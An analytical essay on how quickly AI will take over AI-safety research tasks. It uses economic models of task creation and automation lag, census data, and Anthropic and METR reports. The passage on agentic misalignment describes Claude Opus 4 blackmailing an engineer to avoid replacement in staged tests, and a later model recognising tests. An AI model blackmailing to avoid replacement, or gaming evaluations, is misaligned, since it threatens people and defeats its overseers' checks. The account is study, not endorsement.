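The number of reports of misbehaviour depends partly on how hard companies search and how much they publish, so a company that did less of both would seem to have fewer problems. Many reports came out in the second half of 2026, but that doesn't show that the rate of misbehaviour is rising. Companies were searching harder, and staff found the January break-in seven months after it happened. Anthropic also describes its October report as part of an effort to publish such accounts more often.

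The result would also depend on how finely one divides the work into tasks. The automated audit of Opus 4.5 scored the model on more than twenty traits, from flattery to attempts at self-preservation. One person might count that as a single task, and another might count each trait separately. If the next audit adds a score for coaching a human accomplice, the first person would see a small extension of an old task, while the second would count a new one.

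The cases show that premise 2, that every gain creates new tasks, is too strong. Most of Anthropic's checks on Opus 4.5 repeated work it had designed for earlier, considerably less capable models. A fairer version would be that some gains create new tasks, at irregular intervals. The clearest examples followed changes in how models work or what people let them do. Written reasoning created the need to check for hidden signals, and agents with live internet connections created the need to protect outsiders from tests. By contrast, higher scores on the same kind of exam mostly led to harder exams.

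Someone could measure the rate by counting the checks in each new model's system card that have no counterpart in any earlier card. Until someone does, forecasts have to rely on guesses about the next change of this kind. Barak's vast systems of agents are one candidate. Gleave suggests that as agents learn to plan further ahead, developers will also have to check them for hidden objectives, which could emerge by accident in training or be planted by someone inside the company.

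## Why new tasks tend to fall to people first

Premise 3 of the moving-target argument is that when a change in AI creates a new safety task, existing AI tools will do it badly, which leaves it to people. Economists have described a similar pattern in ordinary work, where new tasks have given people work as machines took over old ones. Another reason, specific to AI, is that a new task lacks the examples and scores that AI training relies on.

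### A model of the race between people and machines

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, treat an economy as a range of tasks ordered by complexity, from N−1 to N. When somebody invents a more complex task, N rises and the simplest task falls out of use, so the range always has the same width.

Another number, I, marks the progress of automation. Machines can do any task up to I, and only people can do the tasks above it. Workers' productivity at task i, γ(i), rises with the task's complexity. A machine produces the same amount per hour at every task it can do, so people have their greatest advantage in the newest and most complex tasks.

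Firms then compare costs. Suppose a machine costs $10 an hour and makes one unit an hour, while a worker costs $30 an hour. At a simple task, where the worker makes two units an hour, a unit costs $15 with the worker and $10 with the machine, so the firm uses the machine. At a task where the worker makes four units an hour, labour costs $7.50 a unit, so the firm keeps the worker even if a machine could do the job.

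The invented figures below assume that firms use machines for every task up to I. People do the rest, so their share of the tasks is N − I.

| | N | I | Tasks in use | Machines' share | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 to 5.0 | 60% | 40% |
| N and I both rise by 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 60% | 40% |
| N rises by 0.5, I by 0.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 80% | 20% |
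| N rises by 0.5, I by 0.3 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 40% | 60% |

If N and I rise at the same rate, people's share of tasks stays at 40%, but their work changes completely. After both rise by 0.5, people have moved from the tasks between 4.6 and 5.0 to those between 5.1 and 5.5, none of which existed before. If that rise takes ten years, machines reach each new task eight years after it appears, a delay called the automation lag. If I instead rises by 0.7 every ten years while N rises by 0.5, people's share halves in the first ten years and falls to zero in the next ten.

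The moving-target argument in effect predicts that N will stay ahead of I in safety work. But the model can't support premise 3, because it already assumes that premise. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines can't yet do the tasks above I and that people have an advantage at complex tasks. They then work out how jobs and wages would change if new tasks do behave like this.

### Workers, horses and wages

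The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, whose role in farming shrank and then vanished when tractors arrived. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *The race between machines and humans*, reply that people, unlike horses, can move into new and more complex tasks, where they have an advantage over machines.

This reply works only if new tasks keep coming fast enough, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find a reason why they might. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to what it produces, which changes what is profitable to invent. Suppose automation pushes the $30 hourly wage down to $24. If a worker makes two units an hour, a machine that used to save the firm $5 a unit now saves only $2, so inventing another machine is less profitable. Inventing new tasks for people becomes more profitable because those tasks now cost less to carry out. Automation slows, task creation speeds up, and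 the two rates move back towards each other.

The balance between automation and new tasks can still fail. If machines become cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, they eventually take over every task in the model. With machines at $1 an hour and workers at $24, a worker would have to be more than 24 times as productive as a machine to be worth hiring. Even without such cheap machines, the forces that restore the balance may be too weak. In a brief for MIT, Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that new tasks needn't appear at the same pace as automation.

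### Whether the same force steadies safety work

This force is probably absent from safety work, because it depends on inventors of automation caring about the wages of the people they replace. Safety researchers mostly use general coding and research agents, which AI companies build for much larger markets. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, observes that automating alignment experiments takes largely the same abilities as automating research on AI capabilities. Developers want those abilities whatever safety researchers earn, so halving every safety salary would barely change when the next coding agent arrives.

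Whether new safety tasks arise doesn't depend on wages either. Protecting outsiders from a badly designed test became a task when companies connected agents to the live internet, and would have become one whatever testers were paid.

Wages may still influence how a team uses the tools it has. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike mentions an informal poll from around the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Managers of alignment teams were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If salaries fell, a manager might give up fewer people for the same tools, but the tools would improve just as fast.

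The moving-target argument contains a possible substitute for the effect of wages. If gains in capability both automate old safety tasks, which raises I, and create new ones, which raises N, then I and N rise together. But since only some gains create new tasks, and at irregular intervals, I could rise for a long time before N does.

Making experiments easier to run could also protect human work for a while, because it becomes more valuable to know which ones to run. Africa wants funders to favour researchers with good judgement for this reason. Cotton-Barratt likewise thinks the prospect of plentiful automated experiments makes it more important to specify what they should measure. This protection lasts only as long as people are better than AI at choosing and specifying the experiments.

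### What census records show about new work

The model's assumption that people do the new tasks has some support in American census data. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used a list of job titles that the Census Bureau updates as new ones become common in people's answers. "Artificial intelligence specialist" joined the list in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. The researchers used software to match what each person had written about their job to the closest title within the same occupation, for the full censuses of 1940 and 1950 and for survey data from 2011 to 2023.

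In the recent surveys, 18.3% of workers had a job title added to the list after 1970. In 1950, 7.2% had one added after 1930. Workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than high-school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. People under 30 did more new work than older workers, and people in cities did more than those in the countryside.

New work also pays better. In the recent data, the raw difference was about 17% (15.6 log points), but much of that was because new titles are more common in well-paid occupations. Among similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium was just under 2% (1.8 log points). It was about 4% (3.8 log points) for jobs linked to new technology and about 1% (1.0 log points) for other new jobs.

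The premium was larger for newer titles, as the recent surveys show.

| When the job title appeared | Premium, all new work | Premium, technology-linked work |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.72 log points | 9.13 log points |
| 1980–2000 | 1.57 log points | 3.89 log points |
| 1970–1980 | −0.82 log points | about zero |

Autor and colleagues think the premium fades because the necessary skill is scarce at first and then spreads. They can't rule out that the newest jobs paid more from the start, because they didn't track the same job titles over time. But the decline appears in technology-linked jobs and other jobs alike, which makes fading the more likely explanation. Falling demand for ageing skills may also have contributed to the decline.

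For somebody considering a career in safety research, a more useful result is that people who did new work were more likely to be doing new work a decade later. Among workers who could be traced from 1940 to 1950, 19.0% of those who did new work in 1940 were doing new work in 1950, compared with 7.2% of those who had been in established jobs. Some had stayed in the same job. But with their background and 1940 job held constant, those with experience of new work were also 1.3 percentage points more likely to have a title that hadn't existed ten years earlier. The moving-target argument depends on people moving from one new task to the next in this way. It is less certain that the experience itself helped them, because adaptable people may have chosen new work both times.

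New work also appears where somebody pays for it. During the Second World War the American government financed large factories in some counties. By 1950 the share of workers in new jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher there than in comparable counties, although the shares had not differed in 1940. Nearly all the additional new work was linked to technology. A funder who pays for a new kind of safety test may have a similar effect on a much smaller scale.

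However, this evidence leaves a serious gap in the support for premise 3, because a title enters the list only after enough people report doing the job. If machines do a new task from the beginning, no worker reports it on a census form, so it isn't counted as new work. The records therefore show that people have done a lot of new work, but not what proportion of new tasks went to people first.

These findings also come from a time of slower technological change. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) summarises a related study by Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, who traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and job advertisements. When a technology is new, 57% of the jobs associated with it require a degree, falling to 34% over 80 years. The number of these jobs peaks after 35 years. Safety researchers can't count on having nearly that long before a task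 becomes routine.

Official figures can also err in the other direction, by missing new work that people already do. The Census list last gained titles in 2018, so it has no new title for people who now read agents' transcripts for a living. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue that payroll statistics record losses in existing work promptly and new work late, and so overstate displacement for years. The same could easily happen in safety research, where the tasks that AI has taken over are easier to name than those that researchers have only begun to do.

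### What a new task lacks

The reasons specific to AI are easier to see with the five properties that Africa thinks determine how soon AI can take over a research task:

- how cheaply somebody can check the result
- how clearly the task is specified
- how quickly feedback arrives
- how much training data exists for that kind of work
- how many fields of knowledge the task combines

A new safety task usually does poorly on at least the first four. There are few examples to learn from because hardly anybody has done the task. It has no benchmark, so developers can't measure how well a model does it or train the model to score higher. Often there isn't even an agreed description of the task to give an AI agent.

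People also start new tasks without examples or a benchmark. Where they have an advantage, it is that they can start with a vague worry and gradually make it specific. But in some economic models AI takes over new tasks quickly, and premise 3 is weaker if those models are right.

The lack of a benchmark also raises the cost of using AI. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI only if the computing, failed attempts and human review together cost less than having a person do it. Suppose a researcher would charge $100 for a task and running an AI agent costs $2. If no test exists and reviewing the answer takes $90 worth of a person's time, using AI saves only $8. With a trusted automatic test that costs $1, using the same agent saves $97.

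### Agentic misalignment, from discovery to routine

Agentic misalignment is Anthropic's name for harmful actions that an AI agent takes without being told to when it faces an obstacle or a conflict, such as blackmailing someone to avoid replacement. The company's work on it in 2025 shows a task passing through five stages: people noticed the behaviour, defined the problem, measured it, improved the model and made the new methods routine.

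People noticed that Claude Opus 4 could resort to blackmail when the model was released in May 2025. Anthropic had it play an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails showing that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. The testers had designed the scenario so that the model's only other option was to accept being replaced.

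This was Anthropic's first assessment of its kind, which it called a pilot. Staff spent dozens of hours reviewing the model's behavior across many variants of the tests. Earlier models turned out to blackmail people fairly often in the same scenario, so the fault existed before anyone thought to look for it.

Next, somebody had to work out what the problem was. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall that at first they did not know what caused the behaviour or which remedies would work outside the scenarios they had tried. Training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, or the behaviour might have spread from training meant to improve other abilities. Or safety training might not have covered such situations, and the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text.

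They came to favour the last explanation. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. Without guidance, the model seemed to treat the test as the start of a dramatic story and act like an AI in science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

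The researchers measured misbehavior by staging opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. They also ran a broader automated audit with situations unlike those in the training data. The audit mattered because a model could learn to pass the staged tests and still misbehave elsewhere.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on similar scenes in which an AI resisted temptation. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios, and they kept about 10,000 transcripts with good behaviour. Training on these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%, but the broader audit showed no matching improvement.

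The researchers then tried a different kind of training data, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. The model did as well on the staged tests with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and it did better on the audit. Claude drafted and revised the users' questions, then wrote the answers and rewrote them to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with that last rewriting step and 19% without it.

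AI therefore did most of the writing, but two details support premise 3. First, the researchers tried using an existing AI model, trained to score answers as human raters would, to choose the best transcripts. This worked even worse than keeping those in which the AI behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues think the scoring model had learned a poor standard of good behaviour for this setting, much as Claude itself had. Second, they had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice data because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the fault they were trying to remove.

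Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. The methods Anthropic developed to solve the problem are now standard at the company.

How long this took depends on what counts as a solution. The blackmail rate was already near zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months after Opus 4. But Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had both trained on scenarios like the tests, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. According to a passage from the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic didn't trust the tests for Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised them. Opus 4.5 did better without such training, so six months is a fairer estimate.

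People contributed most at the beginning, when somebody had to think of giving the model a reason to blackmail, and later, when the score became misleading and somebody had to treat blackmail as one symptom of a wider failure. An agent told only to lower the score could have stopped at 1% and reported success.

### Stating the problem and choosing the measure

Africa thinks most of his own team's research gets stuck at formulation. In March 2026, researchers in three of its five programmes said they hadn't yet found the right precise questions. He gives the example of "deceptive alignment", roughly the worry that a model behaves well only to hide other aims. To test for it, researchers need a definition precise enough to write a test from, and good reason to believe the test captures what worried them. AI can suggest twenty definitions, but in Africa's view people still have to judge which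 one captures the important concern. He therefore expected AI to make this work perhaps only twice as productive over the eighteen months of his forecast.

He also calls the numerical evidence for this view thin, because he knew of no good benchmark for formulating problems. The missing benchmark may slow AI down, as premise 3 suggests, but it also means that nobody has measured how far AI lags behind people at this. There is some evidence against this view. Leike reports that Claude models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 can pass the brainstorming interview Anthropic's alignment team gives job applicants, although having ideas in an interview is easier than choosing the right question for a year of research.

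Cotton-Barratt explains why choosing a measure should be harder to automate than running the experiments that use it. He separates empirical alignment research (designing and running experiments) from conceptual research (working out what alignment should mean and how to measure it). In today's labs the same people often do both, and designing the measure is often the hardest part of an experiment. He still counts that design work as conceptual research, because no score reliably measures its progress.

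An AI agent told to reduce the blackmail rate can try a training method, measure the new rate and try again. If it is told to invent a better measure of misalignment, it has no comparable number to improve. It could compare its measure with an existing one, as Kutasov and colleagues compared the staged tests with their audit, but then somebody has to decide whether the audit measures the right thing.

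Leike calls tasks like this fuzzy, meaning they have no clear, checkable standard of success. Anthropic made little progress on training models for hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although its research on supervising advanced AI focused on them for much of the year. Leike is still fairly optimistic, because several areas of alignment already have usable measures. For example, researchers can test control methods by having AI attack them. Where no measure exists, he suggests writing a scoring guide, letting AI optimise against it, and revising the guide until it is hard to cheat.

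He adds that his field spends only a very small fraction of its research time on judgements of taste, so people could remain essential to every new task even if the field needed few of them.

The obstacle may not last either, because people are trying to remove it. Africa thinks the biggest help would be new ways to check claims about alignment, such as tools that quickly turn a formal definition into predictions for experiments to test. Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting training data and building benchmarks for conceptual research itself. He thinks speeding up this kind of automation is somewhat risky, because it could also contribute to dangerous technologies, but that it would probably do more good than harm.

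## Why general-purpose AI may automate new tasks sooner

AI often doesn't need examples of a particular new task to do it, so a shortage of examples often gives people no head start. A company that wanted software to flag a new kind of message used to need thousands of labelled samples to train it. Now someone can describe the message in a paragraph and ask a general-purpose model to look for it.

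The counterargument is that most new tasks consist largely of familiar parts, some of which a general-purpose model can already do. The model gets better at the rest with each release, often because of training that had nothing to do with safety. People who do the task in the meantime leave records that developers can train on. Once a model does the task well enough, the developer can run thousands of copies. Each new task should therefore start out closer to automation than the last.

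Any of these steps may fail. A task may depend on a part that no model does well, or its records may be useless for training because nobody knows which answers were right. New tasks may also arrive so fast that people stay busy anyway. Recent economic models help show what each side has to assume.

### How data carries over between tasks

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes an economy in which work produces data as a by-product, and the data makes AI better at the work. Each task goes to people or AI, whichever is cheaper.

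AI's productivity at task i is f(i) × A(i)^η. A(i) is the effective data for the task, which includes data from other tasks, weighted by its usefulness for task i. η lies between 0 and 1, so extra data helps less and less. When η is 0.2, a value from one of the paper's illustrations, doubling the data raises productivity by about 15%. f(i) is lower where training gives little feedback or results are hard to check, as with many safety tasks.

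Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI matches people at a task once it has the equivalent of 2,000 examples. A new task has no examples of its own, but an older, similar task has 10,000, each worth 0.3 of an example of the new task. AI starts with the equivalent of 3,000 examples and can take over at once. If the similar task is itself recent and has only 1,000 examples, AI starts with the equivalent of 300. People have to do the new task until they have produced another 1,700 examples. At 100 a month, that takes 17 months, or less if the similar task keeps producing data too.

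The paper's conclusion suggests that whether people do new tasks before AI does could depend on how fast those tasks arrive compared with how strongly data carries over from similar ones. If new tasks arrive quickly, the tasks most like them are also recent, so there is little data to carry over. People do the new work first, which produces the data that later lets AI replace them. If new tasks arrive slowly, data from similar tasks has had time to build up, and AI can take over the new ones soon after they emerge, even if people never do them.

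Farboodi and colleagues prove their results for a fixed set of tasks and only sketch what happens with new ones, in a few paragraphs. If the sketch is right, the rate at which new tasks appear affects how long AI takes to automate them. A burst of new safety tasks would help human workers by giving them more to do and slowing AI's learning of each task, while a quiet period would hurt them by having the opposite effects.

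For a fixed set of tasks, the theorems support the counterargument in the long run. If data can pass between any two tasks, directly or through a chain of others, AI ends up doing nearly all of them, though the last ones can take a very long time. In a version with a fixed stock of capital and no carry-over of data between tasks, the share left to people eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. With η at 0.2, the exponent is −0.25, so the elapsed time has to grow sixteenfold for the human share to halve. In simulations, carry-over changed the level of automation but not this long-run pace. But AI companies aren't keeping their computing power fixed, and when the model lets capital accumulate, full automation arrives within a finite time.

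In another version of the model, there is a core of data-rich tasks, such as coding, whose data is of little use for tasks outside the core. Making the core tasks more useful to each other can delay automation in the rest of the economy, because computing power then earns more in the core. Running alignment experiments is probably close to the core, since Cotton-Barratt thinks it takes largely the same abilities as capabilities research. Working out what alignment should mean is probably much further from the core.

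The model also assumes that data never loses its value, which is doubtful when the systems under study keep changing. Records of how last year's AI system behaved in a test may be a poor guide to a newer one that recognises the test. It is also unclear how well data carries over between tasks within safety research. In Anthropic's lie-detection experiments, training detectors on some kinds of lie helped much less with detecting others. Larger models without special training often did better than the trained detectors, so general ability may matter more than data from closely related tasks.

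### Whether tasks have a maximum complexity

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, people keep working by moving to new, more complex tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that such tasks are only superficially new. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can.

They break work down into "atomistic" tasks, small mental operations that never change, and rank these by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In their account, innovation only combines these operations in new ways. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, which involves deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before chatbots.

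Reading agent transcripts is a similar case. It requires following a sequence of events, noticing anything odd and deciding whether it matters, all of which people had always done. If AI could already do each of these things, the model implies that it could have read transcripts as soon as anyone needed it to, with no automation lag.

That conclusion assumes that an AI able to do all the parts can also do the whole, which isn't always true. An AI that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will get all 20 right only 36% of the time, if its errors are independent and it doesn't correct them. Africa also lists the number of fields a task combines among the things that slow automation.

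In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. If there is a most complex task, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. One reason to expect a limit is that the human brain has finite computing capacity. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and, in a more aggressive scenario, after five. Wages can fall before full automation if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital.

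If task complexity has no limit, some tasks always remain. For instance, if AI takes over 5% of the remaining tasks every year, 60% are left after ten years and 8% after fifty. In that case, wages can rise forever if enough of the work is very complex. Otherwise, they eventually collapse, even though the tasks never run out.

Even an endless supply of complex safety tasks wouldn't be enough to support the moving-target argument, because the model relies on premise 4, that people can do every task, however complex. That premise fails if safety work can become arbitrarily difficult while the brain's capacity is limited.

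### Why people may still earn wages

People may still be paid to do a task after AI becomes able to do it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production, and "supplementary" if growth can continue without more of it, as he suggests may be true of arts and crafts.

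In the long run AI does every kind of bottleneck work, although people may work alongside it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. People doing bottleneck work still earn a wage, because each of them saves computing power that can produce something else. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes 1,000 units of computing, and each unit could produce $0.04 of output elsewhere, that person can earn $40 an hour. If they asked for $50, an employer would use AI instead.

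Restrepo finds that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages would be higher than before AGI. But they would stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. He compares estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain with perhaps 10^54 for all the computers that might eventually exist. Even at 10^18 each, ten billion brains would manage only 10^28.

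This model does not exempt safety work from automation. Restrepo names reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) as an example of bottleneck work that may attract computing power. When he extends the model to science, an efficient economy also gives research an especially large share of computing power at first. Safety researchers could still have paid work, but they would compete with AI on price.

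A shortage of computing power can lengthen the automation lag, because people keep doing a task that AI could already do until employers have enough computing power to make the change worthwhile. If computing power is plentiful, AI takes over as soon as somebody finds a method that works. Wages then drop suddenly for workers who have no other task to move to, because their skill is no longer scarce.

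Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for any shortcoming of AI. That is harder to accept for safety checks, because developers also want a judge that doesn't share the faults of the system being tested. When Anthropic used an AI model to choose training data meant to discourage blackmail, the model seemed to have learned the same poor standards as Claude, so it isn't clear that running it for longer would have helped.

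### The arithmetic of creation and lag

These models don't predict how many safety researchers the world will need, but a simple formula shows what the number depends on:

People needed = tasks created per year × lag in years × people per open task

An open task is one that AI hasn't yet taken over. The figures in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Tasks created per year | Automation lag | People per open task | People needed |
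|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 years | 5 | 120 |
| 12 | 6 months | 5 | 30 |
| 48 | 6 months | 5 | 120 |
| 48 | 1 month | 5 | 20 |

Cutting the lag from two years to six months reduces the number of people needed from 120 to 30, but creating tasks four times as fast brings it back to 120. With a fixed number of people per task, human work shrinks only if the lag falls by a larger factor than the creation rate rises. For example, if the creation rate grows by 50% a year, the lag has to shrink by more than a third every year.

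The number of people per task can also change. If AI assistance let two people handle a task that used to occupy five, the third row of the table would need 48 people instead of 120, even though AI hadn't automated any task sooner. The formula gives the number of people who could usefully work on safety, which may be far more than anyone will pay for.

An average lag is not very informative if AI never takes over some of the tasks. Suppose it never takes over one new task in ten. With 12 new tasks a year, 12 such tasks would accumulate in ten years. Unless some of them had stopped mattering by then, they would occupy 60 people even if AI did every other task immediately.

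The first and third rows of the table both show a need for 120 people, but those people would have very different careers. In the first, a task lasts two years, so somebody who spends three months learning it has 21 months to use the skill. In the third, the same person would have only three months. If learning a task takes longer than the lag, there is no reason to specialise in it, and the work would suit people who can start a new task with little preparation.

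In Farboodi and colleagues' sketch, people have a temporary lead on new tasks because they learn from fewer examples than AI does. If AI learned new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people, the lag before automation could fall to zero. New tasks would then not keep people in work, no matter how fast they were created.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

The best available evidence on which rate is higher is indirect and concerns the pace of AI research in general. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

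The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

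METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

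Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, there might be little time for the lag to matter.

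In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed one model's unusually strong results to more computing power and organisational investment. That may have changed since. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

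Both findings can be right because they concern different companies. Neither shows how soon AI takes over a new safety task. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it's unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work.

Faster progress could reduce human safety work or increase it. Suppose that half of the 12 new tasks a year have clear answers and that all 12 have a lag of two years, so the field needs 120 people. The pace of progress then doubles. If this only halves the lag for tasks with clear answers, the field needs 90 people. If it also doubles the number of new tasks of both kinds, the field needs 180. The second case is more favourable to the moving-target argument, but it assumes that new safety tasks keep pace with capability, and so far they have appeared irregularly.

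### Which research AI speeds up first

The two rates could also change at different times. If AI speeds up capabilities research before safety research, new safety tasks may multiply while the lag stays long. In one rough forecast, capabilities research does speed up first. The forecast predicts which areas of research will first make ten times as much progress a year as they do with today's tools, and scores five areas of safety and five of capabilities from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means AI can speed up the area more easily. The table gives the average for each group.

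| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Plentiful data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
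| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Capabilities research has the overall advantage mainly because its results are easier to measure. An engineer trying to make training cheaper can see at once whether the cost has fallen, whereas someone working on alignment theory may not know for years whether an idea was good. Safety research has the large advantage of depending less on computing power, so a supply of cheap AI researchers should help it more.

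The groups overlap in the forecast, where tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.93 and control research scores 5.78, both above the 5.37 for improving the first stage of model training, which needs enormous amounts of computing power. Alignment theory has the lowest score, 4.04. The highest, 7.35, is for agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Safety researchers can use better scaffolding too, so some gains in capabilities research should shorten the lag for safety tasks.

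The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and asked readers to take the conclusions lightly. The scores combine personal judgement with ratings from three AI models, and the weights are guesses. But the order is fairly robust to one of these guesses. With the other weights unchanged, the weight given to dependence on computing power would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for safety to tie.

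The forecast doesn't predict dates, but it illustrates the danger with a scenario where capabilities research speeds up tenfold in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032. Suppose the creation rate also rises tenfold, from 12 tasks a year to 120, while the lag stays at two years. By 2032 there would be 240 open tasks, enough work for 1,200 people. A field that had needed 120 people two years earlier would probably leave most of those tasks undone. People would still have work to do, as the moving-target argument claims, but the unfinished tasks would make AI less safe.

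### What a wait between models would change

Amodei wants to slow the creation of new problems. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slower gains in capability, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He considers stopping development both infeasible and undesirable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

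The speed limit is a waiting period before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a period of 60 to 90 days for the law, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

To see how a wait could affect the arithmetic, suppose that a company releases a model every six months, each release creates six safety tasks, and a wait adds its full length to the time between releases. The last assumption probably overstates the effect, since staff can keep working on the next model without the new one's help.

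| Wait | Tasks created per year | People needed with a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 120 |
| 14 days | 11.1 | 111 |
| 60 days | 9.0 | 90 |
| 90 days | 8.0 | 80 |

The number of people needed falls only if the lag stays at two years, and a wait may lengthen it. If AI needs four more releases before it can take over a task, a 90-day wait for each stretches the lag from two years to about three. Eight new tasks a year, each lasting three years, would still need 120 people. But people would have an extra year to finish each task, which would also make it more worthwhile to train for.

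The effect also depends on who can use the new model during the wait. If safety researchers can use it while capabilities researchers can't, new tasks arrive more slowly, but the tools for doing them aren't delayed. The forecast of which research speeds up first includes a similar recommendation, that a new model work only on safety for its first month. If safety researchers also had to wait for the model, their tools would be delayed too.

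Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, so other companies' models can keep creating new tasks just as quickly. The six-week delay gives safety researchers more time before the next model arrives, but unless Anthropic repeats it, later models can follow at the same intervals as before.

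## How quickly safety tasks have been automated so far

Nobody has measured the automation lag across the field, but a few tasks have rough dates for when people first faced them and when AI took them on. In 2026, Anthropic also ran two experiments comparing AI agents with human researchers on alignment problems.

### Five tasks with rough dates

| Task | People first faced it | AI first did it usefully | AI did it in place of people |
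|---|---|---|---|
| Training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher | 2023 | April 2026 | April 2026, for small models only |
| Reducing ten known kinds of misbehaviour | Mostly 2023 to 2025 | August 2026 | August 2026, mainly for small models |
| Auditing a new model's behaviour | May 2025 | By November 2025 | Only in part |
| Reading agent transcripts | Some time after 2019 | 2025 | Most of it by January 2026 |
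| Testing whether models can break out of a company's training environment | August 2026 | October 2026 | Unclear |

Taken literally, these dates give lags of two months to more than three years. But most of the dates depend on a choice, and other choices would give very different lags.

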